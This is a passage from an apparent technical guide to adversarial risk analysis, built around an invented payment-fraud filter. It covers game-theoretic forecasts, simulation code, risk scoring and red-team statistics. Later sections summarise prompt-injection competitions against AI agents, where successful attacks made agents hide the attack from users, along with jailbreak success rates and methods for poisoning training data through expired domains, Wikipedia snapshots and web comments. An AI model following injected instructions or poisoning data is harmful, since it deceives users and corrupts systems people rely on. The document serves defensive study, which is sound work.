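The two fractions are equal only because of the figures chosen. The game-theoretic forecast is 71% evasion and 29% poisoning. Although it predicts the fraudster's behaviour, this forecast depends only on the company's losses, so a fraudster would need to see the company's accounts to calculate it.

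### Hidden aims and the worst case

Both solutions assume common knowledge. In the Stackelberg game, the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's aims, because the defence is visible, but the defender must know the attacker's. A small error about the attacker can reverse the forecast. For example, leaving the two measures aside, suppose the company thinks that fraudsters give evasion a 60% chance of success and poisoning 85%. Evasion then has an expected payoff of 0.40 and poisoning 0.35, so the company forecasts evasion with certainty. If the fraudsters actually give poisoning a 95% chance, its expected payoff is 0.45, and they all choose it.

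The game theorist John Harsanyi relaxed the assumption in 1967 by giving each player a private "type", which fixes that player's aims and beliefs. The other players have only a probability distribution over types, but all players must share that distribution and know that they share it. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, object that players would have to disclose their true beliefs about each other, which terrorists won't do, and the same objection applies to fraudsters.

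Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, raise more objections to game theory. People in experiments often don't act as the theory prescribes. A game can also have several equilibria and no clear rule for choosing among them, so two players may each follow a different one. Banks and colleagues concede that none of these objections is decisive, since game theorists have worked hard on all of them.

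Defenders of the older methods reply that an outsider's guess about a criminal's motives may be worse than no guess. Harsanyi objected to the Bayesian approach to games because it is difficult to assign probabilities to an opponent's actions. According to Rios and Rios Insua, Kardes similarly argued for robust games in counterterrorism because it is hard to tell what the adversary is trying to do. A company that takes this advice assumes the most damaging attack for each measure instead of estimating what fraudsters want. The worst-case loss is 30 with the device check and 15 with the review, so the company chooses the review.

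This reply defends worst-case analysis well, but it doesn't help equilibrium analysis much, because finding an equilibrium requires knowing the attacker's payoffs precisely unless one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. Preparing for the worst case can also reduce the defender's utility. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a decision optimised for the worst case can never yield more than the best decision for undisturbed conditions, and that the utility a decision guarantees never rises as the defender allows for larger disturbances. In the invented case, the loss of 15 comes from a fraudster who would lose money by poisoning despite the review. The company would therefore be judging the review by an attack that a profit-seeking fraudster has no reason to make. Worst-case analysis makes more sense where a single successful attack would be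 ruinous, or where the profile contains almost nothing about the attacker's aims.

### Adversarial risk analysis step by step

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) introduced the alternative, in which the analyst advises only one side and treats the other side's decision as an uncertain event whose probability can be calculated.

The simplest case has one possible attack. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), the attacker's utility is 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and somewhere in between for not attacking. An attacker who maximises expected utility will attack if their perceived chance of success exceeds the utility of not attacking. The defender knows neither number but can put a probability distribution on each. The probability of an attack is then the probability that a draw from the first distribution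 exceeds a draw from the second.

With more attacks and more defences, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the possible defences and attacks, and include "no attack".
2. Put a distribution on how much the attacker values each outcome, after costs, and another on how likely the attacker thinks each outcome is. Where the profile has low confidence, make the distribution wide.
3. Draw one value from every distribution. The result is a single imaginary attacker with definite aims and beliefs.
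4. Find the attack that this attacker would choose against a given defence.
5. Repeat thousands of times and count how often each attack comes out on top.

In symbols, let U_A be the attacker's random utility and P_A the attacker's random beliefs about the outcome θ. Capital letters mark quantities that are uncertain to the defender. The attacker's random expected utility is

Ψ_A(a, d) = ∫ U_A(a, θ) P_A(θ | d, a) dθ,

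and the forecast is the probability that attack a maximises it, given defence d:

p(a | d) = P[a = arg max Ψ_A(x, d), over all attacks x].

With K imaginary attackers, the estimate of p(a | d) is the number who choose a, divided by K. The defender then chooses the defence with the highest expected utility:

d* = arg max Σ_a ψ_D(d, a) p(a | d), over all defences d.

P_A describes what the attacker believes, which may be wrong. An overconfident fraudster will attempt an attack that is almost sure to fail, and the company should forecast the attempt. The company's own estimate of whether the attack would work enters separately, through ψ_D.

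In step 4, each imaginary attacker chooses one attack. An earlier method by Paté-Cornell and Guikema used point estimates of the attacker's utilities and made the probability of each attack proportional to its expected utility. Rios and Rios Insua object that someone who maximises utility would always choose the best option, rather than choose each option in proportion to its utility. In their method, all the randomness comes from the defender's uncertainty about the attacker.

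Step 2 requires the most judgement. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues scale the attacker's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and draw them from beta distributions, a flexible family on that interval. If the defender knows only that fraudsters prefer one outcome to another, the computer discards every draw that breaks that ranking. The attacker's beliefs about how the classifier will respond are harder to model. Gallego and colleagues suggest averaging the classifier's own probabilities over the inputs the attacker could have started from, then adding some variance around that average. *Adversarial classification* (2018) includes the attacker's attitude to risk. It subtracts a random cost from a random gain and puts the result into the formula exp(ρ(gain − cost)), where a random positive ρ makes the attacker fond of risk. Such an attacker prefers a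 gamble on a large fraud to a certain profit equal to the gamble's average.

Adversarial risk analysis is closer to game theory than the criticisms suggest. Banks and colleagues show that when the attacker sees the defence before acting, the method recommends the same defence as Harsanyi's solution, with each imaginary attacker corresponding to a type. The method differs in two practical ways. It includes a procedure for building the distribution over types, and the attacker need not hold the same distribution or even know that it exists.

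### A worked forecast

The invented company does not know how confident its fraudsters are. Let X be the chance of success that a fraudster gives to evasion, and Y the chance the same fraudster gives to poisoning. The company treats X and Y as independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that every value is equally likely. The gain is still 1 and the costs 0.2 and 0.5, so the fraudster picks the largest of

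0 (no attack), X − 0.2 (evasion) and Y − 0.5 (poisoning).

Each point in a square with sides of length 1 represents an imaginary fraudster, and the probability of a choice is the area of the region where fraudsters make that choice.

The fraudster attempts neither attack if both would lose money, which happens when X is below 0.2 and Y is below 0.5. These values form a rectangle with area 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

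The fraudster poisons if Y > 0.5 and Y − 0.5 > X − 0.2. The second condition simplifies to Y > X + 0.3. When X is below 0.2, evasion loses money and Y only has to exceed 0.5, which gives an area of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. When X is between 0.2 and 0.7, Y has to exceed X + 0.3, which gives a triangle of area 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125. When X is above 0.7, Y would have to exceed 1, so the fraudster never poisons. The total area is 0.225.

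Everyone else evades, and 1 − 0.10 − 0.225 = 0.675. The forecast is 10% no attack, 67.5% evasion and 22.5% poisoning.

With more attacks or less convenient distributions the areas become too awkward to work out by hand, and the company would simulate. This short Python program carries out steps 3 to 5 for 100,000 imaginary fraudsters:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
n = 100_000
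x = rng.random(n)    # believed chance that evasion succeeds
y = rng.random(n)    # believed chance that poisoning succeeds
gains = np.column_stack([np.zeros(n), x - 0.2, y - 0.5])
choice = gains.argmax(axis=1)    # 0 none, 1 evasion, 2 poisoning
print(np.bincount(choice, minlength=3) / n)
```

For example, a fraudster with X = 0.62 and Y = 0.35 expects 0.42 from evasion and −0.15 from poisoning, so they choose evasion. A fraudster with X = 0.15 and Y = 0.81 expects −0.05 from evasion and 0.31 from poisoning, so they choose poisoning. With this many draws, each of the three printed shares will nearly always be within about 0.3 percentage points of the exact figure.

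Now the company can compare its two measures. Suppose fraudsters cannot tell which one it has adopted, so the same forecast applies to both. The expected losses, in thousands of dollars, are

- device check: 0.675 × 6 + 0.225 × 30 = 10.8
- review of confirmations: 0.675 × 12 + 0.225 × 15 ≈ 11.5

Under the forecast, the device check is the better choice, though both the Stackelberg solution and the worst-case rule favoured the review. The margin is small, because the device check is better only while evasion is more than 2.5 times as likely as poisoning, and the forecast ratio is 3.

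If fraudsters can see which measure the company uses, it needs a separate forecast for each measure, so the formula uses p(a | d) rather than p(a). *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) warns that defenders who place assets predictably because they assume the threat is fixed show the adversary where to attack. It proposes optimising the defence, recalculating the adversary's response and repeating both steps for up to ten rounds or until the defence stops changing.

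### Attackers who cannot see the whole defence

Rios Insua and colleagues liken black-box attacks to games in which both sides move at once. The attacker has to guess the defence, and the defender has to put a distribution on that guess. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) gives the attacker's random expected utility in this case as

Ψ_A(a) = Σ_d [Σ_s U_A(d, a, s) P_A(s | d, a)] P_A(d),

where s is the outcome and P_A(d) is the probability that the attacker gives to each defence. For example, a fraudster who knows the success rates in the invented table, and thinks the device check and the review equally likely, will put the chance that evasion succeeds at (30% + 60%)/2 = 45%.

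Rios and Rios Insua work through a case in which a government decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing the government's choice. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces one class of attacker and a 20% chance that it faces another, and gives each class its own distributions. A simulation with 10,000 draws estimated the probability of an attempt at 84% for the first class and 39% for the second. The combined forecast was 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. Given that forecast, the government's expected utility was 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

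The inputs are illustrative, so the 75% is not a real-world estimate. But the table of utilities implies that marshals are the better choice whenever an attempt is more than about 31% likely. Even a government sure it faced the less aggressive class should therefore choose marshals. The company has a thin margin, so it is much more exposed to errors in its forecast.

In a gray-box attack, the defender has private information. Rios and Rios Insua give an example with two sites that each have half of the defensive resources. An attack on a site fails with probability equal to that site's share. The attacker can't see the split, and the defender believes the attacker overestimates the share at Site 1. The defender may move resources between the sites, and the attacker sees any move and draws conclusions from it.

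The defender does best by shifting 15% of the resources from Site 1 to Site 2. The attacker already believed Site 2 was the weaker site and, in the simulation, still chooses it with 94% probability, even though it now has 65% of the resources. The attack therefore fails with probability 0.94 × 0.65 + 0.06 × 0.35, or about 63%, compared with 50% if the defender had moved nothing. If the defender moves much more, the attacker realises that Site 1 is now the weaker one. The invented company faces a similar problem when it announces a new check, because fraudsters may infer from the announcement where the company had been weak.

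### The regress of beliefs

If fraudsters have to guess the company's measure, they may ask what the company expects them to do. The company then has to consider what fraudsters think it expects, and so on with no obvious end. Game theory stops this regress by assuming common knowledge.

Psychologists and economists describe the regress in levels. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. That is one reason to stop at a low level. Another is that each extra level adds utilities and probabilities that the analyst has to estimate.

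Under Rios and Rios Insua's stopping rule, the defender keeps adding levels as long as there is some intelligence to put into them. At the first level without any, the defender ends the chain with a noninformative distribution, which favours no answer over any other. The defender then has to vary this distribution. If the recommended defence changes, the analysis isn't finished, and the defender should collect more intelligence before acting. In the hijacking example, the government models what the first class of terrorists thinks the government will do. To do this, it needs to know how likely the terrorists think the government considers an attempt. It stops at that level and uses a uniform distribution.

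The company can try the rule on its own table. Suppose that fraudsters know all the success rates but not which measure is in place, and that they assign probability w to the device check. Their expected payoff is then 0.4 − 0.3w from evasion and −0.1 + 0.4w from poisoning, so they evade if w is below 5/7. The company knows nothing about w, so it treats w as uniform between 0 and 1. The forecast is 71% evasion and 29% poisoning, and the two measures have the same expected loss. If the company instead makes w uniform between 0 and 0.8, evasion rises to 89% and the device check has the lower expected loss. With w uniform between 0.2 and 1, evasion falls to 64% and the review has the lower expected loss. The better measure depends on the closing distribution, so under this rule the company should find out what fraudsters expect before it spends any money. It could start with the test payments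 in its logs, which may show whether fraudsters have begun to vary their devices.

### How far the percentages can be trusted

The precision of the 67.5% forecast comes from the arithmetic. The defender has to invent the distributions and also, as *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) points out, the mathematical form of the attacker's utility and beliefs. The forecast also depends on how X and Y are related, even if each remains uniform. The company treated them as independent, so a fraudster who was confident about evasion was no more likely than anyone else to be confident about poisoning. *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Rios and Insua, 2015) includes optimism among the traits of an opponent that an analyst should model, and an optimist would presumably be confident about both. In the extreme case, X always equals Y. Evasion is then always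 the better attack because it is cheaper, and the forecast becomes 20% no attack, 80% evasion and no poisoning. If instead every fraudster is good at one attack and bad at the other, so that Y = 1 − X, poisoning rises to 35%.

The forecast also depends on the cost of poisoning. The company guessed 0.5, but AI agents that manage accounts may make poisoning cheaper. At a cost of 0.3, the forecast changes to 6% no attack, 55.5% evasion and 38.5% poisoning. The review becomes the better measure once the cost falls below about 0.45. This threshold is more useful to the company than the original forecast, because investigators can try to find out whether the cost of running accounts has fallen below it.

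The equilibrium also depended on guesses about costs and success rates, but the calculation treated them as facts. Banks and colleagues say that solutions from adversarial risk analysis tend to be more robust than Nash equilibria because they allow for error in the estimates. The advantage disappears if the analyst makes the distributions too narrow. The method has some experimental support. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) simulated a traveller, such as a military convoy, crossing a network of routes while an opponent tried to make the journey costlier, and found that the traveller benefited from adversarial risk analysis. The simulated opponent knew the payoffs and costs exactly, whereas real attackers know less and the defender may misjudge how much they know.

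Some attackers don't maximise utility. Rios and Rios Insua defend the assumption that terrorists do, citing research that they tend to use limited resources where success is likely. Fraudsters who live off fraud probably weigh costs too, but others follow habit or instructions they bought. Banks and colleagues let the defender model attackers as a mix of several kinds of decision-maker. If one fraudster in five has bought a guide to false confirmations and follows it regardless of the odds, the company's forecast becomes 8% no attack, 54% evasion and 38% poisoning, which again favours the review.

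For attackers who merely repeat themselves, past counts may be enough. If x_i is the number of times that attack i has occurred, and α_i is a weight for the defender's prior opinion, Banks and colleagues use

p(a_i) = (α_i + x_i) / Σ_j (α_j + x_j).

The company knows of 60 thefts and 12 false confirmations. If it counts the thefts as evasion and sets both weights to 1, the formula gives 61/74, or 82%, for evasion and 18% for poisoning. But the company's random check suggested about 100 false confirmations in the year, compared with about 67 thefts. With those totals, the shares become 40% for evasion and 60% for poisoning. The formula also does not count people who considered an attack and decided against it.

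Rios Insua and colleagues list several attackers, including attackers who cooperate, among the unsolved problems. Banks and colleagues extend the formulas to many opponents by forecasting all their choices jointly, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten fraudsters with three options each have 59,049. To save computation, they suggest treating the opponents as independent. That simplification could make a large difference to the company. If ten fraudsters decide independently, the probability that at least one of them poisons is 1 − 0.775¹⁰, or about 92%. If all ten take their beliefs from the same online forum, they all make the same choice, and that probability is 22.5%. The expected number of poisoners is the same in both cases. But with a shared forum, either all ten poison or none do, and ten people filing false reports together could do more damage to the next version of the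 filter than the same people spread over several versions.

An attack missing from the list in step 1 gets zero probability whatever distribution is used. The probabilities still add up to 100%, so the forecast doesn't show that anything is missing. Suppose fraudsters could also bribe an employee, at a cost of 0.5, with a believed chance of success that is again uniform and independent. Then 5% stay out, 59% evade, 18% poison and 18% bribe. Banks and colleagues prove that if every listed attack has a probability above zero, no other defence matches or beats the recommended one against every listed attack, but the proof doesn't cover attacks missing from the list.

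Some defences work against attacks that nobody forecast. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, report that training a model against a distribution of attacks can protect it against entirely different kinds that were absent from its training. That might help the filter catch payments disguised in a new way, but it would not help against an employee who takes a bribe to raise the score at which the company holds a payment.

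## Testing a forecast with risk scores, red teams and later events

The forecast of 10% no attack, 67.5% evasion and 22.5% poisoning depends on guesses about what fraudsters believe. Before spending money based on the forecast, the company can compare it with a ranking based on different evidence and pay testers to attack the filter. Later, it can score the forecast against what fraudsters did.

### Ranking attacks with a questionnaire

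Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe an automated risk score for people who know their own system but not adversarial machine learning. The owner picks one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire. Some questions concern the model and its data. Others ask how easily this attacker could alter inputs or training data, how much of the model's output the attacker sees, and how bad various results would be. The software turns the answers about access and harm into numbers between 0 and 1. For each attack on a fixed list, it then takes these steps:

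1. Multiply the numbers for all the conditions that the attack requires. The product is the attack's feasibility.
2. Take logarithms and rescale them, so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
3. Multiply by the success rate in published experiments on similar attacks and systems, with more weight for closer matches.
4. Do this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, and combine the two likelihoods as 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical).
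5. Multiply by a measure of impact, which rises with the number and severity of the harms, and then by 10. Cap the result at 10.

One of the six test systems was a model that decides which product reviews an online shop shows first. For an attacker posing as a buyer, two kinds of evasion scored highest, at 5.98 and 5.59. Two ways of slowing the system down scored 2.85 and 2.74, and copying the model scored 2.68.

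The developers of the six systems agreed with the rankings. Three experts in adversarial machine learning rated the rankings 9 out of 10 on average for overall accuracy, and the scores of individual attacks 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance. But the experts answered jointly and had seen FRAME's output first, which may have swayed them, and nobody compared the rankings with later attacks. The experts also wanted a question about how many queries an attack needs. Its absence is a serious omission for the invented filter, where an attacker has reason to limit queries.

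A FRAME score is not a probability, mainly because of the rescaling in step 2. Suppose three attacks have feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. Rescaling turns these into 1, 0.5 and 0. The second attack is a tenth as feasible as the first but gets half its score, and the third gets zero although it is possible. If the owner deletes the third attack from the list, the second attack's score drops to zero. The final score also combines likelihood with harm, so a rare attack that does severe damage can get the same score as a frequent one that does little.

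The calculation doesn't measure how many people want to try an attack. Like an ATLAS maturity grade, a published success rate shows that an attack can work, not how often criminals use it. The rates are also rough, because a language model extracted them from papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. Of the papers, 56% concerned computer vision, so a forecast for a payment filter would often have to rely on records that match it only loosely.

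The company can still use the ranking to look for mistakes in its forecast. FRAME's list includes attacks that slow a system down, which the forecast left out. If poisoning ranked above evasion, the company could trace which answers put it there and check whether it had overestimated the cost of poisoning. The list would not help with the bribed employee, because it covers only attacks on machine learning.

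### What a red-team trial measures

A red team's success rate measures the chance that an attempted attack works. The company had guessed that evasion succeeds 60% of the time without a device check. If testers send 100 disguised payments and 60 get through, the company can replace its guess with a measured rate of 60%, with a 95% range of roughly 50% to 70%. The trial can't confirm the 67.5% figure for how often fraudsters choose evasion, because the company decides which attacks the testers use.

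Rare successes are much harder to measure. Suppose that a certain disguise gets a $100,000 transfer past the invented filter once in 100,000 independent attempts. If p is the chance of success and n the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 1,000 tests, the chance that the disguise works at least once is about 1%, so the red team will almost certainly report that it never worked. With 100,000 attempts by fraudsters, the chance is about 63%.

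A trial with no successes gives only an upper limit on the success rate per attempt. After 1,000 failures, a standard 95% interval for that rate runs from 0 to 0.37%, and at the top of that range 100,000 attempts would produce about 370 successes. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks on language models, shows how software can understate this uncertainty. Where no attack had succeeded, resampling the data gave an interval from 0 to 0, while the exact calculation allowed a rate of up to 3.6%.

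### Extrapolating from a trial to deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from failed tests. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one query can get a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, the elicitation probability p, for every test query. They then convert it to a score,

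ψ = −log(−log p),

and look only at the ten highest scores. Let ψ(n) be the score that one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b.

They fit a and b to the ten scores, solve for ψ at a much larger n, and convert that ψ back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The line implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies log p by the same factor. In a hypothetical trial, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the testers can forecast that one query in 10,000 will reach 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will reach 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, without having seen any query that effective.

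Jones and colleagues extrapolated over up to three orders of magnitude, for instance from 100 queries to 90,000. Their forecasts for the most effective query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, against 34% for the tail method, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure the developer.

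The invented filter gives the same payment the same score every time, so repeating a test would be pointless. But the score is continuous, so testers could record how close each held payment came to passing and extrapolate from those that came closest. They would have to check that these also follow a line.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate in the number of attempts. They ask what share of harmful requests a model will eventually answer if an attacker repeats the attack N times on each. A simple method takes each request's success rate in a small trial and assumes that it stays the same, so a request that failed 100 times gets a rate of zero for ever. Their method, SABER, treats the rates as draws from a beta distribution. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeeded at least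 once in n attempts, the forecast for a larger N is

S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n))·(n/N)^α,

where α comes from the fitted distribution. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. In tests with 159 requests, three attack methods and two models, SABER predicted the share at 1,000 attempts from 100 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simple method's average error was 12.04 points.

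Later data fitted less well. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others rarely or never, a pattern that a single beta distribution could not reproduce. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found no fixed power law in the success rates of medium-sized open models. The choice of judge may matter more than the choice of curve. In the same study, people reviewed answers without knowing how two automatic judges had labelled them. For one model, they found 14% of the first judge's "successes" harmful, against 79% of the second's. Even a perfect extrapolation from the first judge's labels for that model would therefore mostly predict false positives.

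Two other papers try to estimate the probability of rare events with fewer tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples, and offers a more efficient way to estimate such probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into more likely steps. They keep the worst tenth of the results, search near those prompts for worse ones, keep the worst tenth again, and multiply the proportions. If three rounds each keep a tenth, and a fifth of the last group exceeds the danger threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They needed as few as 200 tests, but their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real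 use.

### Attackers who share and learn

The 63% figure is based on the assumption that every attempt has the same small chance of success, independently of the others. But fraudsters attack the same filter, so a weakness that lets one attempt through can let others through too. Suppose that one in 1,000 versions of the filter has a hole through which 1% of attempts succeed, and that the other versions have none. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 100,000. But if fraudsters make 100,000 attempts on one version, the chance that any succeed is only about 0.1%, and if any do, about 1,000 will. A company that can absorb one loss but not 1,000 would prefer the attempts to be independent.

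Fraudsters also learn from failure. Suppose a fraudster's chance of success on each attempt starts at 1 in 100,000 and doubles after every 100 attempts. The probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 64%, about the same as for 100,000 independent attempts at the starting chance. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and they say adaptation is one reason real queries may differ from test queries.

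The simple formula can also overestimate the success rate of repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from the security firm Gray Swan for strong prompt injections against that model. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Some targets were probably much harder than others, so repeated attempts on them added little.

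### Public competitions

The largest trials with human attackers are competitions in which anyone can try to break AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make agents with simulated tools break rules they had to follow, such as rules on private data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition, limited to attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

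| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the later competition, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which have successors. These percentages depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could watch an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and 12.8% of submitted attacks succeeded. Neither rate measures a determined attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. In the 2025 competition, attackers broke every model on every target behaviour. Attacks also transferred between models, especially attacks that had beaten the more robust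 ones, so one person's discovery could help many others.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks "rather than real-world attack frequencies". Their participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause, whereas real attackers would have to find this out. The bound applies to the competition's models and conditions, and attackers who can adapt over several turns might do better.

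Success rates also go out of date quickly. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) lists published rates from 13% to 98% for attacks on agents that operate a computer. Its 40 attempts to reproduce several of those techniques on newer models all failed. By the earlier calculation, 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 9%, and the attempts used fixed templates that weren't adapted to the newer models. NIST concluded from its experiments on agent hijacking that tests must adapt, because red teams can find new weaknesses in systems that resist known attacks. For the same reason, a company that trains its filter on a red team's attacks needs new attacks for the next trial.

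The route of attack can matter more than the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated red team, but on average failed on 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that the agent processed. If the invented company had tested only disguised payments, it would not know how its system handles false reports.

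### Scoring the forecast against events

Once a fraudster has acted, the company can grade its forecast with the Brier score, which meteorologists use for weather forecasts. For several possible outcomes it is

B = Σ_k (p_k − o_k)²,

where p_k is the forecast probability of outcome k, and o_k is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. If evasion occurs, the company's forecast scores

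(0.10 − 0)² + (0.675 − 1)² + (0.225 − 0)² = 0.166.

A forecast of equal probabilities for the three outcomes would have scored 0.667. If poisoning had occurred, the company would have scored 1.066, which is worse.

A single evasion cannot settle which forecasting method is better. The equilibrium forecast of 71% evasion and 29% poisoning would have scored 0.163, and a reckless forecast of 100% evasion would have scored a perfect 0. If the company's percentages are correct, its forecast will do better than the reckless one over many events, averaging 0.484 against 0.65. Even then, the company would need about 25 independent events before its average lead over a forecast of equal probabilities was twice the random error. The 12 known false confirmations all came from one ring, so they are closer to one event than to 12.

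Developers of language models can score forecasts on far more data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a model OpenAI had not yet released and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They froze the main GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results from real use. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but for GPT-5.4 the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay as it was for the previous model. One kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7. The company should likewise compare its forecast with both last year's shares and equal probabilities.

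### Missing attacks and forecasts that change behaviour

Fraudsters who decide against an attack leave no record, so the invented company can never test the 10% probability it gave to "no attack". It can only score the other two outcomes, whose probabilities rescale to 75% for evasion and 25% for poisoning. The forecast then scores 0.125 if the attack is an evasion and 1.125 if it is a poisoning, while a fifty-fifty forecast scores 0.5 either way.

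Undetected attacks can change whether the forecast beats a fifty-fifty guess. When each of the 60 known thefts and 12 known false confirmations counts as one event, the forecast's average score is 0.29 (lower is better), and it easily beats fifty-fifty. On the company's estimated totals of 67 thefts and 100 false confirmations, it averages 0.72 and does worse than fifty-fifty. With 30 false confirmations, the low end of the company's range, it would average 0.43 and do better again. The company therefore has to examine more confirmations before it can tell whether its forecast beats fifty-fifty.

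Attackers have good reason to avoid detection, so records of later events can miss successful attacks. In most scenarios in the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer hid it from the user. An operator who relied on users' complaints would have missed most of those successes. Using the same detector for the forecast and the outcome doesn't solve the problem. Williams and colleagues applied the same automatic graders before and after release, so the two counts can agree perfectly while both omit misbehaviour the graders can't recognise.

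Acting on a forecast can also make it false. If the company expects evasion and introduces the device check, fraudsters may turn to false reports. The original forecast then scores badly, although it may have been right about what they would have done without the check. To avoid this, the company should score only the separate forecast it made for the measure it adopts.

Forecasts for the measures a defender rejects remain untested. Williams and colleagues can score their method only on models that OpenAI releases, so a forecast alarming enough to stop a release would never be checked against real use. The payment company could leave the device check off for a random tenth of accounts and watch what fraudsters do there. That would be a fairer test, but those customers would be less protected, and fraudsters who identified the accounts would concentrate on them.

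## Keeping tampered data out of training

The invented company trains every version of its filter on data that strangers helped to write, so some of it may be poisoned. The company can check the data before training and train in a way that limits the influence of a few bad records. Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, whose developers collect far more data than anyone could read.

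### Where poisoned data gets in

Outsiders usually get their chance to tamper with training data while it is being collected. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, describes two attacks on data from the web. The first, split-view poisoning, targets datasets that are only lists of web addresses. An attacker buys an expired domain on the list and changes what later users of the list will download. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. In the second, frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the false text before other editors can remove it. Attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

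Comment sections are another way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated the path of a malicious comment through a typical data pipeline. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they injected, and the later filters kept 5.5% of those. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

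0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents has to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, although moderators and login rules would stop some posts. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route because the crawler doesn't save their text.

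The other entry points require more access or more trust. A company that buys data depends on how carefully the seller collected it. Customers or contractors who supply labels may lie. An organisation that downloads a finished model inherits the effects of whatever was in its training data, which the organisation usually cannot inspect. An insider or intruder can change stored data before training or the model's weights afterwards, and checking the data would not reveal a change to the weights. In the invented company, the ring's false confirmations come in as labels, while the intruder in the attacker profile could overwrite the filter.

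### General damage and backdoors

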